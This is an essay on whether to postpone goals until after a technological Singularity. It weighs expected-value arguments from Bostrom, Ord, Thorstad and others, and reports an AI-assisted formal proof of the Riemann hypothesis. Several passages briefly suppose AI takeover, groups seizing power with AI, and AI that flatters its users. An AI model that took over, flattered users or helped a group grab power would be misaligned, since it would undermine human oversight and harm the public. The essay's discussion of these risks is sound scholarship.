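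The prospect of an intelligence explosion strengthens this argument. Bostrom expects superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, to outperform today's thinkers on the fundamental questions of science and philosophy. The best way to make progress on those questions may therefore be to postpone some of them and work to make competent successors more likely. He calls this "a strategy of deferred gratification".

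He says that philosophy bearing on existential risk should not wait. He also says in a footnote that he doesn't want everybody to stop doing pure mathematics or philosophy. He suggests that, at the margin, some of the best minds might turn to theoretical problems where it matters whether the solution comes a little sooner.

Bostrom also describes deferring a goal as delegating the task to successors, so "deferred gratification" isn't quite the right name for it. A philosopher loses little by delegating if she only wants somebody to know the answer, but if she wants to understand it herself, she has to live long enough to hear it and be able to follow the explanation.

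Häggström called Bostrom's view "wise and balanced", but he noticed a problem with valuing discoveries by how much sooner they arrive. Two of his friends announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day as another group. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the two efforts were independent, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without either paper the proof would have taken another ten years. By this measure, each paper is worth nothing, because the other would have supplied the proof that day, yet the two together are worth ten years. The measure works for one person deciding what to add to everyone else's efforts, but not for valuing a whole profession's work, so advice that is sound for one mathematician could be bad if every mathematician followed it.

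A commenter on Häggström's post objected that people seldom know when they will need a result. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, about a century old, was part of the basis for Google's early search ranking. The commenter argued that finding the theorem fifty years later would not have mattered, but finding it two hundred years later would have. Häggström replied that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. That is true, but it means that calling a problem "non-urgent" is often a guess.

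At least one Fields medallist has since made the kind of move Bostrom had in mind. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the medal in 2026 and then announced he would join OpenAI (Nichols, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, 2026). Tsimerman said that AI safety was the most important issue of our time and that a machine-learning laboratory was the best place to work on it.

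### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of "easier later"

As part of his argument, Bostrom predicted that mathematics would get much easier, and for finding proofs this came true within twelve years. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how regularly the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a research version of its model Claude had improved a related result but could not resolve the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested it would be solved in 2050. In mid-November the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, as Häggström recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026).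 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

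Alpöge had been deferring the problem himself. In his announcement, quoted in Fernando Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026), he writes that as a student he secretly planned to take it up decades later and tried to learn every tool he might need by then. When he and Claude worked on it together, he supplied part of the approach, but he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He describes the result as both a dawn for science and the loss of a "guiding light".

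If the goal is only to have a proof, the case for waiting is strong. A mathematician who chose AI safety in 2014 over ten years of work on the Riemann hypothesis would probably not have delayed its solution, since expert forecasts in late 2026 still put it nine or more years away. Less famous problems have become easier to solve. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a test in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. For seven of them, at least one system gave an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

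The mathematician in 2014 would have done well to wait for better tools, but she didn't have to wait for a superintelligence or the Singularity. The tools would also have been worse if all her colleagues had waited with her. Tao points out that AI systems learned from theories that human mathematicians had built and rebuilt over centuries. It therefore matters a good deal that Bostrom limits his advice to some people at the margin.

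Tao also distinguishes having a proof from what mathematicians usually want from one. He describes five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. In the last stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI had greatly sped up finding and verifying proofs. He warned in August that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain.

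The Riemann hypothesis was in that position by the end of November. It has been proved, but understanding why it is true is a different goal. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read through the proof's 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people understanding to count as one. Redefining the word doesn't make the hypothesis unproved, so their complaint is better read as one about the goal of understanding. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, tells students that understanding is the goal, and looks forward to getting it from this proof.

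The goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis has several parts. People who wanted to know whether it was true lost nothing by waiting, but those who wanted to prove it first lost their chance on 20 November. Those who want to understand it still can, and they now have a proof to study. Tao expects the later stages to remain slow and human. He may be underestimating what machines will do in those stages, since his suggested date for the Riemann hypothesis was 24 years too late.

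Some of the value of doing mathematics doesn't depend on the answer being new. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than two hundred years earlier. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and found a pattern that held for higher powers too. He did not prove the theorem, but he learned a lot. The work had value as part of his education, which nobody else could have done for him, even though on Bostrom's measure it had none as a discovery, because it didn't make any result available sooner.

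In 2014 Häggström considered the objection that the value of mathematics lies in ordinary humans doing the work, and found it arbitrary and "anthropochauvinistic". He thought the objection might hold for music or chess, where audiences care who the performer is, but he doubted that taxpayers would fund mathematics because mathematicians enjoy it. That is a good reply to a request for public money, but it has less force against someone deciding how to spend her own free time.

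Ethics is a weaker case for "easier later" because no program can check a moral claim the way Lean checks a proof. People could accept the Riemann proof without trusting Claude. If a superintelligence claimed that the suffering of insects matters as much as that of people, they would have to follow the argument themselves or trust the machine. Whether they should trust it would depend partly on its values, so they would need some ethics of their own before they could safely rely on its moral advice.

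Häggström thinks the proof's effect on mathematics is "small potatoes" compared with what it suggests about AI. Mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so he fears a superintelligence nobody can control may be close. If he is right, the best evidence for deferring mathematics is also evidence that little time remains for the goals that cannot wait.

### Whether the aftermath can take care of itself

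If a superintelligence were bound to sort everything out, few goals would need to be pursued before the Singularity. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1998, thinking that what happened after the Singularity could take care of itself. This fits his belief at the time that any superintelligence would discover the true morality and act on it.

Bostrom (1998) replied on 22 November in a mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, which tried to explain what he meant by a "singleton". This was a possible form of world order for which he said he still lacked a really good definition. The idea had more to do with global efficiency than with being a single mind, and a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones. It would exclude, for example, the kind of wasteful race to colonise space that the economist Robin Hanson had described. Its efficiency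 could serve any of a large number of goals, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

For all anyone knew, he wrote, several paths were possible after the Singularity, and which one happened might depend on human choices up to the final moments before it. He therefore thought people should try to understand the possibilities so that they could bring about the one they liked best.

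Bostrom replied only that choices made before a Singularity might matter. That answers someone who sees no reason to think about the aftermath, but he did not say which choices.

### Problems for which help comes too late

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list which goals can wait and which cannot. They start with a sceptic who argues that people should prepare only for alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people intend, and leave everything else until after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, the sceptic says, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.

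MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in many cases. If AI is about to make drug discovery dramatically faster, extra effort searching for drugs by hand has limited value, because it makes a meaningful difference only until the AI arrives. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences to come late, so they see limited value in preparing for those now, though they would like at least some people to develop expertise in them.

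MacAskill and Moorhouse's first objection is that some challenges will arrive before AI can help with them. AI might disrupt how a society reasons together before anyone can use AI to govern the disruption. A group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence, even a perfectly obedient one, might not restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since an AI-driven takeover is surely easier when powerful humans are helping the AIs.

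People can sometimes do better by delaying a problem than by trying to solve it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement to ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or unless there is wide approval. Humanity could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern space settlement before it begins. Deferring the question this way still requires work now to reach the agreement.

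The chance to influence some other challenges comes before the challenges themselves. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones their armies build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost sixty years with little change. Their evidence for the timing is fairly thin, mostly private correspondence with senior international civil servants. A treaty from 2027 may also not bind anyone who commands a superintelligence, but even one that only slows the first claims on space would give people more time to seek advice.

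Some preparations take years. Negotiators need time to agree on a treaty, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. If humans are still making the important decisions, they will rely partly on what they already know, and they may not learn fast enough once an intelligence explosion is under way. Political leaders and chief executives also hold their posts for years, and those in office when superintelligence arrives will help decide what people use it for.

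One kind of opportunity lasts only while nobody knows who will end up with power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They say a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

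This follows if each equal increase in a country's share is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root. A guaranteed share of 0.2 is then worth about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A country that doesn't know whether it will win should take the deal. Once it has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth 0.45, so it has no reason to share. Both countries therefore have to sign before they know the result, and the agreement has to bind the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree to stop a small group from taking complete control, but the people who stand to gain that control will resist more as their prospects become clearer.

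The remaining objection is that early work can affect how soon AI help arrives and whether people can use it. Gathering good data on a problem or stating it precisely can bring help sooner, and a few months could matter a great deal when AI is advancing very fast. Officials may be unable to use the best systems because of procurement rules or worries about confidential data, or they may not trust them. Reforming the rules and building trust take time.

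Early decisions also affect the advice a superintelligence gives. It could help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, or refuse and offer only advice that serves the public. It could flatter its users or encourage them to question their views. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its instructions are to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. This is partly an ethical question, and developers have to build some answer into the system before anyone can ask it for a better one.

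Finally, superintelligence might be available only to the leaders of a few companies or to almost everyone. If only a small group has access, others may find it hard to hold that group to account.

The sceptic concludes that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for. The argument fails because calling a machine "aligned" doesn't specify whom it serves, when it becomes available or what people have done by then that can't be undone. The counterexamples are mostly plausible reasoning about events that have not happened, so they don't show how large each danger is, but one good counterexample is enough to refute the sceptic's conclusion.

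MacAskill and Moorhouse write about preparing for an intelligence explosion, so their list doesn't help with the cello or the dying patient. But it does change what the woman could do for the Singularity. She might spend her evenings campaigning for a space treaty or getting safe AI tools into government offices. Neither would require her to build a superintelligence or make one arrive sooner.

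## How very long time horizons are used to justify waiting

If the woman with the savings expected to play the cello for a thousand years after the Singularity, she might not mind putting it away for twenty years. Premise 4 is the general claim that the time afterwards is so long that people lose little by waiting. The length of the future also increases the importance of premise 2, that effort now changes what happens, and of premise 5, that effort spent on other goals is taken away from the Singularity.

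People often confuse the calculation of what she loses by waiting with the calculation of what she would achieve by spending her evenings working toward the Singularity. The early Singularitarians didn't write out either calculation, so the formulas below are reconstructions, except those taken from later philosophers.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a good arrives at a steady rate for T years, and a person postpones its start by d years without moving its end. She loses the fraction

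d / T.

Someone with 40 years left to play who waits 20 years loses half her playing time. If she has 1,000 years left, the same wait loses her 2 per cent, and if she has a million, 0.002 per cent.

The percentages fall only because the total grows. She loses 20 years of playing in every case, and those years are no shorter for someone with a million more to come. It still makes sense to call the loss small, in the way that a week of flu is small in a long life. But a low price isn't a reason to buy. If she will have her thousand years whether or not she practises this evening, she gains an evening's music by practising and gets nothing in return for giving it up. (If cheapness were reason enough to wait, she would have the same reason again when the twenty years were over.)

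The fraction also depends on the assumption that a year of music counts the same whenever it comes. Economists often value later benefits less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, postponing a steady good by 20 years reduces its value by about 45 per cent. It then hardly matters whether the good lasts a thousand years or a million, because the distant years add almost nothing to its value.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects this kind of discounting. He accepts that a dollar is worth less to people who will be richer, but says the same isn't true of well-being itself. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit. His reasons therefore apply better to the clinic than to the cello, since the woman may simply prefer to have her own music sooner. This is a problem for premise 4, because the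 clinic's patients are the ones who can't wait.

### What the diverted effort achieves

A reason to wait has to come from what she does with the evenings instead. Let e be the amount by which her work raises the probability of a good Singularity, v the value that success would yield each year, and T the number of years it would last. Let b be the good she could do now. Working on the Singularity is better when

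e × v × T > b.

Suppose the clinic would save 100 life-years, and a good Singularity would give 8 billion people 1,000 extra years each. Success is then worth 8 trillion life-years, and the break-even value of e is 100 divided by 8 trillion, or 1.25 in 100 billion. If everyone gained a million years instead, the break-even value would be a thousand times smaller.

In this formula, the long horizon multiplies whatever effect she has, e. If e is zero, no future is long enough to make the work worthwhile, and if e is negative, a longer future makes the work more harmful. The effect could be negative if her savings went to a team that used them to hurry past its safety checks. So even someone willing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous benefits needs evidence about the size and sign of e.

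A person can sometimes get that evidence. In *How much should we value life?* (2021), a programmer on the forum LessWrong did a similar multiplication for his own life. He calculated that a 10 per cent chance of living 100,000 years gives an expected life of 10,000 years. If he expected 50 more years and valued them at $10 million, he put the cost of his risk from driving at about $250 a year. At 10,000 years he put it at $25,000, and concluded that driving was probably not worth it. (Strict proportion would give $50,000.) His survey-based guess about living to see the Singularity is shaky, but driving certainly kills people, and accident records show roughly how often. By his reasoning, the woman should worry more about the risk of driving to her cello lesson than about the time the lesson takes.

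The effect of a donation on the Singularity is much harder to measure. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made one of the more careful attempts in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today, and they compare insecticide-treated bednets with several ways of improving that future. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

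For work on AI they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 per cent, so $100 buys one chance in a trillion of saving the future. How much that is worth depends on how many people the future contains:

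| Expected number of future beings | Lives saved per $100 on AI risk | Lives saved per $100 on further asteroid detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 0.00003 |

Even on the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, the AI work beats the nets by a factor of 4,000.

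Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" behind estimates of this kind. Their figure of 0.1 per cent is well below the median answer of 5 per cent in a survey of AI researchers. But the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes is only their judgement, and any error in it changes the result by the same proportion.

The asteroid figures have better support. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had tracked over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, for $71 million. For the asteroids still unfound, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 150 million chance that one at least ten kilometres across hits the Earth in the next century. They assume a 1 per cent chance that the impact would cause extinction, and that advance warning would cut this by a twentieth. Both assumptions are guesses, but astronomers can count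 asteroids. Finding the rest would cost at most $1.2 billion. The estimated benefit per dollar is about three million times smaller than the AI figure, so asteroid detection needs a much larger future to justify it. On the restricted estimate, the nets do far more good per dollar.

Their figure for AI can also go into the woman's calculation. If a saved life is worth about 50 years, then nets provide 100 life-years for $8,000. At their rate, $8,000 spent on AI risk raises the probability of success by 8 in 100 billion. This is about six times the break-even value when everyone gains a thousand years, so if they have overestimated the effect tenfold, she should buy the nets. If everyone gains a million years, they could have overestimated it by a factor of 6,000 and the AI work would still be the better choice. I suspect very long horizons appeal to people in large part because they let a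 person act on a very poor estimate of e.

Two things make e smaller in practice. The first donors to a neglected field usually achieve more than later ones. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they say they are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work. Her effect is also smaller if she gives time instead of money, since an evening without music may yield only half an hour of useful work.

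A long future also doesn't show that the work has to happen now. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could put money into a fund and spend it when a good opportunity to help the far future appears. To prefer working now, the woman needs a reason to think the chance to influence the Singularity will soon be gone.

In October 2001, Yudkowsky suggested that people on the Extropians list try pretending that everything they did had to be finished by 2008 to do any good. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj replied that this would make them as short-sighted as the people who had caused so many of the world's problems, and that just convincing a small group to work together would take about six years. Yudkowsky answered that six years is a long time in absolute terms, and that he could plan for 2008 while also asking what would happen to a mind that lived for a trillion subjective years. This combination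 of a short deadline and a very long future makes the cello look easy to postpone and the research look urgent, since without the deadline the research could wait too.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied both kinds of reasoning to settling space. While people wait, stars shine on empty planets, and energy that could have supported happy lives is wasted.

He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Using technology that engineers had already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

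10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. Each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he gives a lower figure, based on 10 billion biological humans around an average star. The loss is then still over ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom argues that these numbers make the probability of ever settling space matter more than the date, though he acknowledges that they first look like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a billion years contains about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. A second's delay therefore loses an enormous number of lives but only a tiny fraction of the total, while an existential catastrophe could lose all of it. Delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, so even a slight change in the probability of settling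 space outweighs them.

Bostrom puts the exchange rate at more than 10 million years of delay for a single percentage point of risk. The formulas above reproduce this. A delay costs d/T of the future and a gain in safety is worth e of it, so the two balance when d = e × T. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. (This treats success as nearly certain to begin with. If it isn't, a percentage point is worth more, since going from 50 to 51 per cent makes the expected future 2 per cent better.)

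Bostrom concludes that "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!", and that standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into it. On this view, the woman should pass over the clinic unless it makes extinction less likely. But the paper contains no estimate of how much anyone's work would change the risk, which she would need to know before choosing a particular project. Bostrom's argument also differs from one for deferring other goals, because it gives one goal priority over the rest without promising that anyone will return to the clinic's patients later.

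Bostrom's title has probably added to the confusion between the two calculations. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the cost of expanding into space late, but writers who use it to argue for the importance of the far future typically mean the cost of failing to expand at all. Someone who hears only that the waste is astronomical could easily conclude that humanity should hurry.

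Ord shows why safety wins by drawing the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and measuring the area under it. If everything happens δ years later and the end date stays fixed, humanity gains δ years at today's level and loses δ years at the final level. The cost is about

(final level − present level) × δ.

The length of the future doesn't appear in this expression, but raising the chance of survival is worth a share of the entire area, so its value doubles if the future is twice as long. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, advancing all progress by a year is about as valuable as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks the second is much more achievable, because advancing progress by a year might take roughly a year's work from everyone alive. His comparison assumes that humanity spends most of its time near its best level. If value grew exponentially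 until the end, advancing progress would matter far more, but he doubts that such growth could last so long.

Even the expansion of the universe does little to weaken the argument for waiting. Galaxies pass out of reach every year, but Ord (2020) estimates in *The Precipice* that the annual loss is about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach.

This reasoning assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) also considers the case where the end date depends on progress. If people will eventually invent something that kills everyone shortly afterwards, bringing all progress forward by a year also brings extinction forward by a year. People then lose a year of life at the present level without gaining one later. The essay compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving,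 which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one fewer. In this case, delaying progress by a year loses nothing and adds a year of life as it is now. Whether postponing the Singularity loses anything therefore depends partly on what eventually ends humanity, which nobody knows.

Bostrom's conclusion is also weaker for anyone who holds a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling the galaxies, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He calls this a large disaster but puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so the woman might reasonably choose the clinic.

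He then argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance that some of them will live that long below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, far more than the 40. Safety becomes vital again, but so does speed, because anyone who dies of old age in the meantime gets nothing. Bostrom leaves the balance between safety and speed open in this paper, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models it for people now alive.

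### The 1998 argument about a year's delay

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already argued about speed and safety on the Extropians list. On 4 December 1998, Bostrom wrote that he was "pretty sure" it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that would dramatically increase everyone's chance of surviving it.

Yudkowsky replied that his answer would depend on how the year affected the chance of a Singularity. He did not "morally care" when it happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. The universe had already taken fifteen billion years, so he thought the trade-off between time and probability was "all in favor of probability". He was in a hurry mainly because he believed a longer wait made humanity more likely to wipe itself out.

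So they agreed that a year of lost time was cheap, and disagreed about what the year would do to the odds. Neither wrote down a formula, but a simple one brings out the dispute. Let p be the chance of success if people go ahead now, p′ the chance after a year of extra preparation, and h the chance that something else destroys humanity during that year. Waiting is better when

(1 − h) × p′ > p.

If the chance of success without waiting is 50 per cent and the risk of catastrophe during an extra year is 1 per cent, waiting has to raise the chance of success to just over 50.5 per cent. Losing one year of a thousand-year future raises that requirement by only about 0.05 of a percentage point. The time horizon therefore has almost no influence on the answer, which depends on how dangerous the year is and how much people would learn in it.

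Bostrom thought that sooner might be a good rule of thumb but was not always better, because it depended on circumstances such as the state of nanotechnology at the time. Yudkowsky answered two days later that circumstances could change how much harm a delay did, but never whether it did harm. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. This is a poor comparison, because people who spend a year on precautions should be less stupid at the end of it. His confidence makes more sense given his belief at the time that a well-built superintelligence would find the true morality for itself. If so, preparation could hardly raise p′, and waiting would only add danger.

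Yudkowsky and Bostrom also meant different things by success. Yudkowsky meant that a Singularity would happen, while Bostrom meant that people would survive it. If a year's delay greatly improved the chance of human survival but slightly lowered the chance of any Singularity, Bostrom would favor it and Yudkowsky would not. The delay would also matter far more to people alive at the time. At the 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky mentioned, about 55 million people would die during that year, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's population. A large improvement in everyone's odds would still justify the delay, but a tiny one would not.

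Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, although people might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat before the truck picked up speed. He suggested building in safeguards, such as a rule that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He also thought that keeping humans alive would be a worthwhile precaution even on Yudkowsky's view, since it would take only a small share of the universe's plentiful resources and human life might turn out to have great moral value after all.

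The exchange ended there. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both accepted the long time horizon but disagreed about what it implied. Bostrom wanted to use the time before the Singularity to make it safer, and Yudkowsky wanted to shorten that time.

### Whether the extra years stay valuable

Multiplying by T assumes that the millionth year is worth as much as the first. If people would be bored by then, the product is too large.

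Boredom reduces what a person loses by postponing her goals, but it also weakens the reason for postponing them. Suppose the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, so each added year is worth less than the last. The woman who waits 20 years out of 1,000 then loses about 1 per cent of the value instead of 2, because the years she gives up are in effect the last and dullest ones. If she would tire of the cello after 60 years, she loses nothing by starting late. But a million-year life is now worth only about 32 times as much as a thousand-year life, not 1,000 times, so lengthening the horizon from a thousand years to a million lowers the break-even value of e by a factor of only about 32.

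Bostrom raised the problem in 2003 when he observed that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. He answered that future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by extending people's lives and expanding their minds, and that it was not at all clear that their value would fall off sharply. The problem matters most to someone who hopes to live through the million years herself. It is less serious on an impersonal view, because new people can enjoy what earlier people have tired of.

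Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, tried to show that someone with a very long life need not run out of things to enjoy. He argued that one inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough, and proposed solving complex problems that are new to the solver. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can enjoy working out the solution. Once she knows the method, another scrambled cube is much less fun, and she has to find a new game.

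A more intelligent mind gets bored with a problem sooner because it recognises more quickly that the problem resembles others it has solved. Yudkowsky argued that it also gains access to new problems, and that these outnumber the ones it has lost interest in. Humans tire of puzzles that would occupy an ape for years, but they also have mathematics and chess. If a growing mind gains interesting problems faster than it can exhaust them, it never has to repeat itself.

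Abstract puzzles might not hold anyone's attention for a million years, so he added emotion. People already enjoy the smell, taste and chewing of food as well as the end of hunger, and he imagined redesigning human drives so that they also rewarded each stage of solving a hard problem. He also imagined expanding the social emotions through ever more complex games with other people. He considered it cheating to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre directly, or to remove the capacity for boredom so that someone could happily carve table legs for a thousand years.

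The number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions, but the number of enjoyable ones may not, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he lacked the mathematics to prove that it does. His main evidence is a single comparison between apes and humans. He also called the discussion "rather shaky" because it assumes that future minds keep some of the human mind's design. The page now has a note that his later Fun Theory Sequence has replaced it.

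If fun theory is right, it supports a large v × T for minds that keep changing, but it gives less support for a large v × T from playing the cello. A person could probably run out of new things to do on the cello in much less than a million years, and under the theory she would then move on to harder problems with redesigned emotions. Her life could be very long and interesting, but much of it may consist of things she has never wanted to do.

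Yudkowsky also noted that in a future without serious danger, nobody could have the satisfaction of saving a loved one's life. He suggested that people might have to make do with helping each other conquer kingdoms in online games. He wrote that anyone who wanted to save the world should do it now, because they would never get a better chance.

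## Problems with reasoning from very long horizons

The calculations in favour of waiting multiply by T, the number of years a good lasts after the Singularity. So far T has been an assumption, sometimes a thousand years and sometimes a million. But those years count only if somebody survives to live them, and small yearly risks to survival add up quickly.

### How risk shortens the future

Suppose humanity faces the same chance r of extinction every year. The chance of lasting t years is (1 − r)ᵗ, and adding up these chances over all future years gives an expected duration of about

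1 / r.

At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the expected survival time is 1,000 years. There is an even chance that the end comes within about 700 years, and the chance of lasting a million years is roughly 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Anyone who expects a billion years must believe that the yearly risk averages about one in a billion. The same formula applies to the woman with the savings. If medicine abolished ageing but she still had a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal accident each year, she could expect 1,000 years with her cello rather than a million.

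A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent barely weakens the claim that she loses little by waiting. A 20-year wait takes away about 2 per cent of her expected playing time, the same as with a fixed horizon of 1,000 years. But she passed over the clinic because success would do an enormous amount of good, and the risk makes that good much smaller, since a thousand-year future contains a millionth as many years as a billion-year one.

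In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that two beliefs held by many people who want to reduce existential risk are in tension. They believe that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Ord, for instance, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

He counts in centuries, so from here on r is the risk per century. Let v be the value of one century of human life. If v and r never change, and a catastrophe ends everything, the expected value of the future is

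v × (1 − r) / r.

A risk of 20 per cent a century makes the whole future worth four centuries like this one, while a risk of 0.1 per cent a century makes it worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. She raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v / r, which counts this century and the expected future after it. Multiplying the two gives

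f × v,

and r has dropped out. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

Greaves and MacAskill estimated that spending $100 on AI risk raises the chance of survival by one in a trillion. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, survival is worth five centuries of life for 8 billion people, or 4 trillion life-years, so the $100 buys about four life-years. The same money buys about 1.25 life-years if spent on bednets. The advantage of AI work therefore falls from a factor of tens of trillions to about three. The estimate depends on a guess about what $1 billion of research achieves, and that guess could easily be wrong by more than a factor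 of three.

Thorstad tries more generous assumptions and finds that most of them don't help. He keeps the risk at 20 per cent a century and considers someone who cuts it by a tenth. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, her work is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, her work is worth 4.5 centuries. If she could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, but value did not grow, her work would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

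### Whether the risk will fall

The argument from a long horizon does work if today's high risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", when it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it, and then reach safety. Thorstad models this with a risk of 20 per cent a century during the perils and a much lower risk afterwards. The table gives the value, in centuries of life at today's level, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

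| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The argument requires the period of high risk to be short and the later risk to be tiny. A later risk of 0.01 per cent a century corresponds to an expected future of about a million years, but if the period of high risk lasts 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving it.

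Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and thinks none is strong enough. First, humanity might grow wiser, for example by uniting, so that countries no longer ignored the risks they impose on each other. But China and India each already have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would make safety less than seven times as important to them. Second, rich societies might spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption. This argument relies on Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, which treats consumption as the source of the risk, while most people who think the risk is high worry about new technology. Third, people might settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and a small colony on Mars would offer little protection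 against a hostile superintelligence.

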